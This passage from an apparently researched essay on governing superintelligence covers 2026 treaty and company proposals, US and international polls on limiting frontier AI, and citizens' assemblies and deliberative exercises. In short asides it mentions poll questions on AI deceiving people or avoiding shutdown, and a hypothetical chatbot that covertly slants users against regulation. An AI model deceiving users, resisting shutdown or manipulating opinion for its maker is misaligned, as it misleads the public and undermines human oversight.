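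The data centre bill would restrict trade in the other direction, by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without laws comparable to those it requires from Congress. Those laws include labour standards and limits on electricity prices as well as safety reviews, so a country with strict AI safety laws might still not qualify. It would be hard to defend all these requirements as protecting one moral standard.

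### The proposals of 2026

The more prominent proposals of 2026 give the public little formal power. In March, former presidents, Nobel laureates and AI scientists joined The Elders, a group of retired leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, in signing *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). It urges governments to act with an urgency that reflects "both scientific evidence and public concern". The Statement also pairs science with the public, but in The Elders' text public concern is a reason for governments to act, and nobody has to get the public's permission. The signatories want a "more inclusive global dialogue" without saying who would take part or whether governments would have to follow its conclusions. Bengio, Russell and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, backed both texts, so support for the milder one doesn't imply rejection of the stronger.

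The Elders also complain in their declaration that armies are putting commercial AI into weapons too soon. This is the only part of the declaration that the Martens Clause could directly support, through the legal review of those weapons.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" which, according to the Prime Minister's Office, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these requires public consent. The humans in control might be a few ministers or engineers, with no say for the public.

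On the same day, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may surpass people. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's abilities grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

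Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But under their proposal the companies would agree on the limits, and loosening them would not depend on public approval. This is close to the Statement's first condition, except that it requires agreement among developers instead of scientific consensus. Companies can also abandon voluntary limits, as Google did with its promise on weapons. In September, according to Roll Call, Casar had said of voluntary commitments that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

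### Impossible conditions and permanent bans

Some critics think nobody could ever satisfy the Statement's two conditions. One reader of thezvi's article asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both, and suspected that the Statement was an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. People usually come to accept a technology by using it, whereas the Statement would require their agreement beforehand. But society could learn from early car crashes, and it might not survive a comparable mistake with superintelligence. Medicines already have to pass safety tests before sale, so the safety condition is not absurd, though requiring public agreement in advance has far fewer precedents.

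Ball objects on practical grounds that researchers may have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. thezvi replies that nobody can prove such a system safe, and that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This makes the first condition easier to meet, but somebody must still run the experiments. Ball warns that if only an approved group may run them, that group has a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel".

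Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball. Ball's position makes some sense, because a conditional ban gives great power to whoever decides when it ends, while a permanent ban requires no such decision.

This fear is easy to understand, because one draft treaty would reserve permanent seats for five states and the other would begin with two. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it creates less than the present course does. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* raises the opposite worry, that a ban would restrain democracies while China, North Korea or criminals went ahead. That objection is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against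 a treaty that both the United States and China enforce, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can track.

A public consent clause could make permanent control by a few states less likely. For instance, the treaty might lapse after ten years unless the parliaments of most member states renewed it. But then the ban could end because legislators had lost interest, even though the technology was still as dangerous.

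## What does the public think about limiting frontier AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in recent polls a majority oppose building superintelligence under current conditions. But when pollsters offer a regulated alternative, only about a fifth to a third choose an outright or permanent ban. There is less evidence from other countries, and surveys have not yet shown whether people's objections are mainly moral.

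### The pace of development

The best American data come from probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random rather than relying on volunteers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of this kind, conducted in February with 5,119 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports another, conducted in September by the polling centre AP-NORC with 2,140 adults. Blue Rose Research (2026) instead used online panels to survey 6,594 people in March. All three surveys asked about the pace of AI.

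| | Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Blue Rose Research | Ortutay and Sanders (AP-NORC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 26% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | 15% | Almost none |

The Pew and AP-NORC results are nearly identical overall, but among people who gave an opinion, 75% in the Pew survey thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Opinion may have shifted between February and September, but a likelier explanation is that AP-NORC didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, and undecided people mostly picked "about right" or "too slow".

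People can also like AI and think it is moving too fast. In the Blue Rose survey, only 41% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's future, so at least 16% thought it was moving too fast without being pessimistic.

Many Americans want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. When it asked again in the summer, 68% said so. But in Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 39% trust neither main party to handle AI well. So a large share of the public must want more regulation from a government they doubt can regulate AI effectively.

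### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a poll three days before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the main results, and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the full report by the polling firm, Bryson Gillette. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and rated a list of its benefits and risks.

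Three polls from 2026 asked about similar limits in different ways. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a second Bryson Gillette survey. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports a Data for Progress poll about the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a June survey by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The institute also gives some of the results in *The AI Safety Majority*.

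| Poll | Sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once it is proven safe and controllable |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 likely voters | Should Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | More than two-thirds agreed |
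| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or an outright ban? | 66% standards, 21% ban |

These results can be reconciled by looking at the answers each poll offered. When a poll allows only a yes or no to superintelligence, people who dislike the present situation say no, including those who would be satisfied with strict safety rules. When pollsters offer those rules as a separate answer, most people choose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, similarly concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

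In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of voters supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards, and 47% preferred to let the data centre go ahead. About a third of the initial support for a ban was therefore opposition to a data centre without rules.

Another weakness of the Data for Progress question is that it combined a pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. Common Dreams also describes the ban as covering AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down, which is narrower than the sponsors' definition.

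The Future of Life Institute's 64% is the figure closest to the Statement's own demands, but it supports the demand for proof of safety much better than the demand for "strong public buy-in". Bryson Gillette counts people as "not bought in" whether they never want superhuman AI or only want proof of safety first. More than half of this group only wanted proof of safety. If scientists did prove the technology safe, those people might have no further objection, and strong public buy-in could then be fairly easy to get. Hardin, citing a poll, wrote for the institute that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. That may be true today, when nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe.

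Respondents to the 2025 poll most preferred that international scientific organisations make decisions about advanced AI, with national regulators a close second. They didn't ask for a public veto.

The same poll also shows why support for a policy can mislead when measured on its own. 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% supported both. These views are consistent if the slow development starts after the pause, but some people probably approved of anything that sounded cautious.

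### What people would give up

A poll may overstate support for limiting AI if it doesn't mention the downsides. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a nationally representative Gallup survey that did mention one. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% preferred maximum speed with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that aims to keep America ahead in technology and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

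In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. So at least 59% wanted both the rules and a US lead, but Gallup didn't ask which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

A December 2025 Fox News poll came closer to asking this. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters chose careful development even though the other option mentioned China, but "careful" is an attractive word, and choosing it is different from agreeing to let China win.

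Researchers at the University of Maryland presented people with the argument that regulation harms innovation. Respondents were receptive to it, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals tested (CISSM, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This is good evidence that people still support ordinary regulation after hearing a serious objection.

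That support can shrink when a question mentions a tradeoff, though majorities still favored regulation in two polls that mentioned one. *Instead of Listening to Americans*, from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight even if it slowed progress. The two questions differ in other ways, so the tradeoff may not explain the whole gap. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

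None of these questions was about superintelligence, and banning that might mean giving up much more. But in the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A stricter test would be to ask people whether they would still support the ban if it delayed a cure for cancer by ten years, or if China refused to join.

### Seven countries

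All the polls above are American. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied in three ways:

- They aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
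- Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. This understates their preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. These figures suggest that when the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 60% of the time. That majority is much narrower than the 80% to 9% in the Gallup survey. Respondents choosing between proposals had no "unsure" option and also had to weigh the other two features. The main analysis also includes people who failed an attention check, and careless answers tend to pull a result towards 50%.

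People in every country surveyed supported regulating AI, most strongly in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese respondents showed no statistically significant preference for safety over innovation, and Indian respondents showed only a modest one. Brazilians slightly preferred that technology firms rather than governments write the rules, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

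Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. These results are awkward for anyone who wants a treaty, because an agreement on frontier AI would need China and the United States most.

This study included India, Brazil and South Africa, which makes it much more representative of the world than most. But it covered no low-income country and relied on online panels. It also tested kinds of regulation, not a pause or a prohibition, so it can't show whether the Chinese or Indian public would support a ban on superintelligence.

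### Would these answers count as conscience?

A poll is better evidence of public conscience if people give moral reasons for their view, know something about the subject, hold the view over time and keep it after hearing the costs. The Gallup and Maryland surveys show that support for regulating AI holds up fairly well when people hear the costs. There is much weaker evidence that people support it for moral reasons.

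None of these surveys measured moral conviction about superintelligence in the way that Horowitz and Maxey did for autonomous weapons. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, 66% rated possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of power becoming concentrated in whoever creates it. Respondents could have given the extinction answer simply because they don't want to die, which is an excellent reason but not by itself a moral judgement. They could also have given it because they think a company has no right to expose everyone else to the danger, which is a moral objection.

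Open-ended answers are more revealing than multiple-choice ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Americans "hate AI with a visceral passion" that is hard to capture with multiple-choice questions. The researchers read the comments but did not formally code all of them, so this is an impression rather than a measurement. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), one man responded to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in moral terms, calling OpenAI "traitors to humanity". Yet respondents to the poll were more supportive of using AI in military targeting than of using it in war generally.

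The Rutgers survey has perhaps the best hint of a moral reaction to AI. The share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Unlike worry, which tends to be about danger, anger tends to be about something people think is wrong, although someone can also be angry about losing a job.

Whether opponents are well informed depends on how you measure knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested people on what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down. Knowing that it can is likely to make people more worried, so part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Lundgren and Tallberg used more neutral questions, such as one about deepfakes, and also found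 more support for regulation among knowledgeable people.

People who work with AI are more divided. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52% of workers in AI and machine learning supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. They may understand the benefits better, but many earn their living from AI, and people who call themselves experts can overestimate their expertise.

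General concern about AI has been stable recently. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in 2026. But since 2023 that share has risen from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

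Other measures of public opinion have moved more. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

These surveys don't show whether opposition to superintelligence itself is stable. Bryson Gillette's figures of 64% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 come from different questions put to different groups, so they don't show a decline.

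### How much voters care

People can support a limit on AI without letting it affect how they vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Only about 2% of all voters both thought AI would probably kill everyone and put it in their top two priorities. Another quarter expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, so people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

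Some respondents may not have meant their answer very seriously. Others may think the danger is distant, or that voting can't prevent it. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

AI also competes with more familiar problems for voters' attention. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), likely voters' main issues in July were threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) and healthcare (13%).

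People can hold a moral judgement without making it a political priority. Nearly everyone thinks bombing hospitals is wrong, but almost no one would name it as a top election issue. When voters give a judgement low priority, politicians can ignore it without losing many votes, and organised groups have more room to shape what governments do.

### When AI can change the verdict

Unlike a landmine, a chatbot might persuade people not to ban it. Several experiments have found that talking to a chatbot can shift people's political views, although a change seen straight after a conversation may not last.

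A company could also try to persuade people without their noticing. For example, its chatbot might mention the drawbacks of regulating AI but not the benefits whenever the subject came up. Users would at least be on their guard if the chatbot openly defended its maker, but they couldn't correct for a bias they didn't know about. Pollsters would then record the resulting opinions as the users' own.

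Open persuasion doesn't necessarily corrupt public conscience, since people ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument. A chatbot could also help them understand a complicated subject. But the company asking for permission to build superintelligence may also control the chatbot. Suppose a developer's model talks to millions of people about superintelligence and a majority then approve of building it. That majority would be more convincing if the model had argued both sides equally well, or if people had also consulted sources the developer didn't control. Opponents could use chatbots too, so a majority against superintelligence would need the same scrutiny.

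So far there is little sign that people change their minds about AI just by becoming familiar with it. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Concern about AI barely changed in those two years. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily AI users were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

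AI companies and their critics also use more traditional means of persuasion. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies are therefore funding both sides, but the money goes largely to elections in which few voters are thinking about AI, so a candidate who wins with its help hasn't necessarily persuaded anyone about superintelligence.

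## Would citizens' deliberation be a better measure?

Deliberation among ordinary citizens is probably a better measure of public conscience than a poll, because participants hear evidence and have to justify their views to each other. But in many of the exercises on AI so far, people answered alone or AI companies helped organise the discussion. The results have influenced how models behave but have not limited how powerful they become.

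### From adding up opinions to giving reasons

Rob Sparrow, the philosopher who doubts that polls can establish what public conscience requires, looks to deliberation instead. In his 2017 article for the ICRC blog, he distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a mere sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusion people reach by deliberating. He takes the Martens Clause to refer to the conclusions of an open and inclusive debate held at many levels and in as broad a community as possible.

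Debate is supposed to add authority because people who want to convince others must offer reasons that others could accept. Suppose a truck driver opposes self-driving trucks because he would lose his job. That reason alone may not persuade a nurse, so he would do better to argue that it is unfair for workers to lose their jobs to a technology while its owners keep the profits. The nurse can test that argument, for instance by asking whether he would also have banned the machines that replaced dockworkers. Sparrow thinks this pressure moves people away from narrow self-interest and towards the common good. The more perspectives people bring to the debate, the more confident he is that reason supports the conclusion.

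Even if the driver has only learned to disguise his self-interest, as a cynic would say, he still has to persuade people who don't share that interest, and many bad arguments fail that test. But a prejudice that everyone in the room shares will pass it easily, which is a good reason to want a broad community.

Sparrow gives expert opinion some extra weight, since judges and academics deliberate too. But he is wary of experts on new weapons, who tend to come from the powerful countries developing them and often have ties to the military. Frontier AI has a similar problem, because many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that build them.

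Sparrow makes a good case that a considered public judgement would deserve respect, but he gives little help in finding out what that judgement is. He doesn't specify when a debate has reached a conclusion, who may announce it, or what conscience requires if people still disagree, as they have about capital punishment for centuries. He opposes autonomous weapons himself, but he didn't claim that public deliberation had condemned them, because one person's arguments can only be a small contribution to it.

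### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a practical substitute for a debate among everyone. It is a group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate and give a judgement. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known kind, and Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such bodies a permanent part of city government, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). A typical assembly might run as follows, with invented numbers:

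1. The organisers send invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen people, and 500 volunteer.
2. They hold a second lottery among the volunteers, using quotas so that the final 100 match the population by age, sex, region and education. This is called stratification.
3. Members read a briefing, which people on different sides of the issue should have checked for balance.
4. They question experts and campaigners.
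5. They discuss the issue in small groups, with a facilitator who makes sure that everyone gets to speak.
6. They draft recommendations and vote on them.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that status and gender often make a large difference to how long people speak in a group, which is a reason for having the facilitator.

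Stratification can't correct for a trait that nobody measured. If 30% of the population are enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are twice as likely as others to volunteer, then about 46% of the volunteers will be enthusiasts. The assembly could match the census and still over-represent enthusiasts. Organisers can reduce this bias by paying members, and by asking volunteers what they think of AI and setting quotas based on their answers.

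### Measuring a change of mind

A deliberative poll uses similar methods, but participants don't make joint recommendations. They fill in a questionnaire, read a briefing, talk in small groups, question experts and then fill in the same questionnaire again. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the aim is to show what the entire public would think under good conditions.

The organisers often also survey a control group of people who don't deliberate. Suppose support for testing AI models before release rises from 50% to 62% among participants. If it also rises from 50% to 55% in the control group, perhaps because of a scandal in the news, deliberation accounts for only about seven of the twelve points.

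Even those seven points might not reflect a change of conscience. People could have learned a fact from the briefing, found a moral argument convincing or wanted to agree with the others in their group. The organisers would have to ask people for their reasons to tell these apart, as a good pollster would. They should also pay attention to opinions that don't change, because a moral objection that survives a weekend of good counterarguments is firmer than one given in a two-minute survey.

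### What the AI exercises did

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public input into AI, gathered principles for a chatbot from roughly 1,000 Americans. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the two organizations trained a model on these principles, and that in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. The exercise is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. But participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them, and the result did not bind Anthropic. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

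OpenAI ran a similar but more international exercise for *Collective alignment* (2025), recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 sensitive prompts and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

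The 80% figure may be somewhat inflated, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. OpenAI's internal reviewers also decided how to handle the disagreements. They adopted some changes, postponed others and set the rest aside as unworkable or wrong in principle. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. If the exercise was meant to find the public conscience, this is backwards, because conscience should matter most for the most basic rules.

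OpenAI's exercise was a survey by Sparrow's standard, because no participant had to answer anyone else's objections. In later work that reused the prompts, OpenAI let people write their own criteria for a good answer but did not show those criteria to the other participants.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has come closer to what Sparrow had in mind. In 2022, it ran a forum with Meta where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that a later forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring theme of these discussions was that people accept various uses of chatbots if companies properly inform them.

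In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as the user having to approve an action before the agent finalised it. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. The lab has also run forums with Meta in which 550 participants discussed AI wearables such as smart glasses (*AI Wearables*).

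Only one of the lab's recent AI polls was about a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI act in October 2025. The act regulates algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare, and does not deal with frontier models. Because only 52 Coloradans took part, a figure for that state could easily be wrong by 13 points in either direction.

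| Exercise | Participants | Did people deliberate with each other? | What could the result change? | Who could ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 | No, they voted on statements | The behaviour of a test model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | No, they ranked answers alone | The wording of the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Stanford forum on agents, 2025 | 503 | Yes | How companies design agents | All six companies |
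| Stanford poll on Colorado's act, 2025 | 254 | Yes | Legislators' view of the public | Legislators |

None of these exercises could have stopped a company from training a more capable model, and neither could the Global Dialogues, in which the Collective Intelligence Project puts questions about AI to people around the world. In one round, described in its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Project asked how much leeway agents should have. The answers may well help a company build an agent that people like, but the company could still go on to build superintelligence.

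Global deliberation on AI is at an earlier stage. A Global Citizens' Assembly of 105 people began work in January 2026, but *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports that its subject was the food system. Democracy Without Borders reports that a coalition launched at the Paris AI summit planned to involve 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026. Another group is campaigning for a permanent "citizens' track" in international AI governance. It published a white paper on 6 July 2026 to coincide with the opening of a UN dialogue on AI governance (University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026)). In September, the Citizens' Track on AI was still designing its community assemblies.

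### Ireland and France

Citizens' assemblies have influenced national law on other subjects. Ireland's 2018 vote to repeal its constitutional ban on abortion began with a citizens' assembly. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens, with a judge as chair, spent five weekends on the issue. 87% of the members voted against keeping the ban in full, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and the government proposed the amendment that voters approved.

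Assembly members and referendum voters answered different questions, so the closeness of the assembly's 64% to the 66% of voters who chose repeal, which supporters of assemblies often point out, is weaker evidence than it seems. The referendum was about removing the constitutional ban, so its closest equivalent in the assembly is arguably the 87% vote, which overestimated support by about 20 points. The 64% vote is also relevant, because voters knew that the government planned to allow abortion on request in early pregnancy. On either comparison, the assembly correctly identified which side had a majority.

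France gave its citizens a much wider task. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot worked on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", whether to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Of their 149 proposals, Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and ministers and parliament weakened many of the others. When the members graded the government's response in 2021, the average mark was about 3 out of 10. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

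The Irish assembly had no more legal power than the French one. It succeeded partly because its question was narrow and partly because only a referendum could change the constitution, which left the final decision to voters. In France, the politicians who had promised not to filter the proposals still had the power to do so.

An assembly on whether companies may build superintelligence could address a question as narrow as Ireland's. But the United States has no national referendums, so the assembly's answer would go to the president and Congress, much as the French proposals went to Macron and parliament. An assembly on "how to govern AI" would have even less influence, because a government given a long list of recommendations could easily adopt the least demanding ones and claim that it listened.

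### Letting the public write the rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, would give public deliberation a formal place in AI training. He starts from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a private company's list can't make a model's power legitimate, for two reasons. Nobody can fully follow how a model reaches a particular decision, and the model doesn't belong to any political community whose members could argue over its rules and accept them as their own. Publishing the principles reduces the opacity, at least for the system as a whole, but it doesn't provide the missing community if the company wrote them.

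Abiri therefore wants each country to write its own AI constitution, in a process shaped like an hourglass:

1. The government educates the public about AI.
2. Anyone can contribute ideas and concerns, for example at public hearings or online.
3. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups writes the text, partly in private so that they can compromise.
4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps by referendum.

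Developers would have to train every model above a certain size or capability on the constitution. A special court would hear complaints and build up case law. For instance, if a lending model refused loans to qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, the court's ruling would become training material for later models. Retraining a model after every judgment would be impractical, so the same model might stay in use even if the plaintiff won. Governments could enforce the system with fines, or by protecting compliant companies from some lawsuits.

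This would be much harder to ignore than the exercises that companies have run. But Abiri presents it as a thought experiment, and it assumes that constitutional training works as its developers claim. It also regulates only behaviour, so people who never wanted a superintelligence would gain very little from one that obeyed a constitution the public had ratified. Abiri also recognises that a company operating in many countries may be reluctant to train a different model for each.

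*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more modest scheme for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years, after three months of briefings. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, researchers and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. To sell models to the federal government, a company would have to train them on one of the three.

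Frazier's proposal gives citizens a real choice, whereas in Abiri's scheme professionals write the text. But a company could pick whichever of the three constitutions restricted it least, so the council's strictest choice might have no effect. Companies could also give up federal contracts, though Frazier thinks few would. He may be right, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company will sometimes risk government business over the terms of use.

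### Small groups and artificial ones

Critics often object that 100 people are too few to represent a country. If a truly random group of 100 votes 60 to 40, support in the whole population could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. An assembly of that size can reliably detect a large majority but not a narrow one. This limitation matters less for public conscience than for an election, since a judgement that only 52% of people share can hardly be called a dictate of public conscience.

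The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI-assisted deliberation can include much larger groups, overcoming the limits of samples of tens or hundreds. But using AI to summarise 100,000 comments doesn't make the commenters representative, and the summary may distort what they wrote. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values expressed in AI models' output are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries in the comparison.

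A more ambitious idea is to give everyone an AI agent that deliberates on their behalf. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with 746 people, who had to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred taking part themselves, but sending an agent closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between using the single AI and taking part themselves.

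People changed their views less when an agent spoke for them. If deliberation has authority because it makes people answer objections, this is a serious loss. Even those who spoke for themselves were talking to machines, so the experiment can't show whether people would be as satisfied with agents as with a discussion with their neighbours.

Influence was also unequal. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent got a result closer to its owner's wishes if the owner told it to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. The choice of model also mattered. People who knew how to instruct an agent would therefore have more say, which is the inequality that facilitators try to prevent in human groups. When the researchers asked agents to write rules for governing swarms of AI agents, the discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents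 already agreed. If a group of real citizens agreed that quickly on a new technology, an observer would suspect that they hadn't thought hard about it.

### Who asks the question?

Whoever writes the briefing can influence participants' conclusions even if everything in it is true. A briefing on superintelligence could begin with cures for cancer or with human extinction, and both would be fair subjects. Stanford's lab asked academics and nonprofits to vet its materials on agents for balance, and some of them also answered participants' questions. This is a good safeguard, but a stronger one would be to give half the groups a briefing by supporters of a technology and the other half one by its opponents, then compare their conclusions. If the conclusions differed, they would reflect the briefing more than the public's views.

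Vetting the briefing doesn't help if the sponsor has chosen a convenient question. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both assume that people will use agents. Participants asked for safeguards, but nobody asked them whether companies should release agents at all. Meta fairly calls the result "considered feedback", which a company can accept or decline.

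Involving companies has some advantages. They have money, technical knowledge and the power to change their products the next day, and their engineers might not read a report from a forum that excluded them. A company can reasonably help run a discussion about how its agent should ask for permission. Helping to run one about whether it may build a superintelligence is much less reasonable, because the company has too much to gain from a yes. A parliament or court could choose the question and the briefing team instead, and charge the companies for the cost.

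Frazier's council would need similar protection. Experts from government and industry would prepare its training materials, and a federal centre that tests AI models would vet them. The same centre would assess the candidate constitutions and could call the council back to suggest amendments. The centre would have no vote, but the council's 100 members would be new to the subject and would depend on it for much of what they knew.

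### Everyone who wasn't chosen

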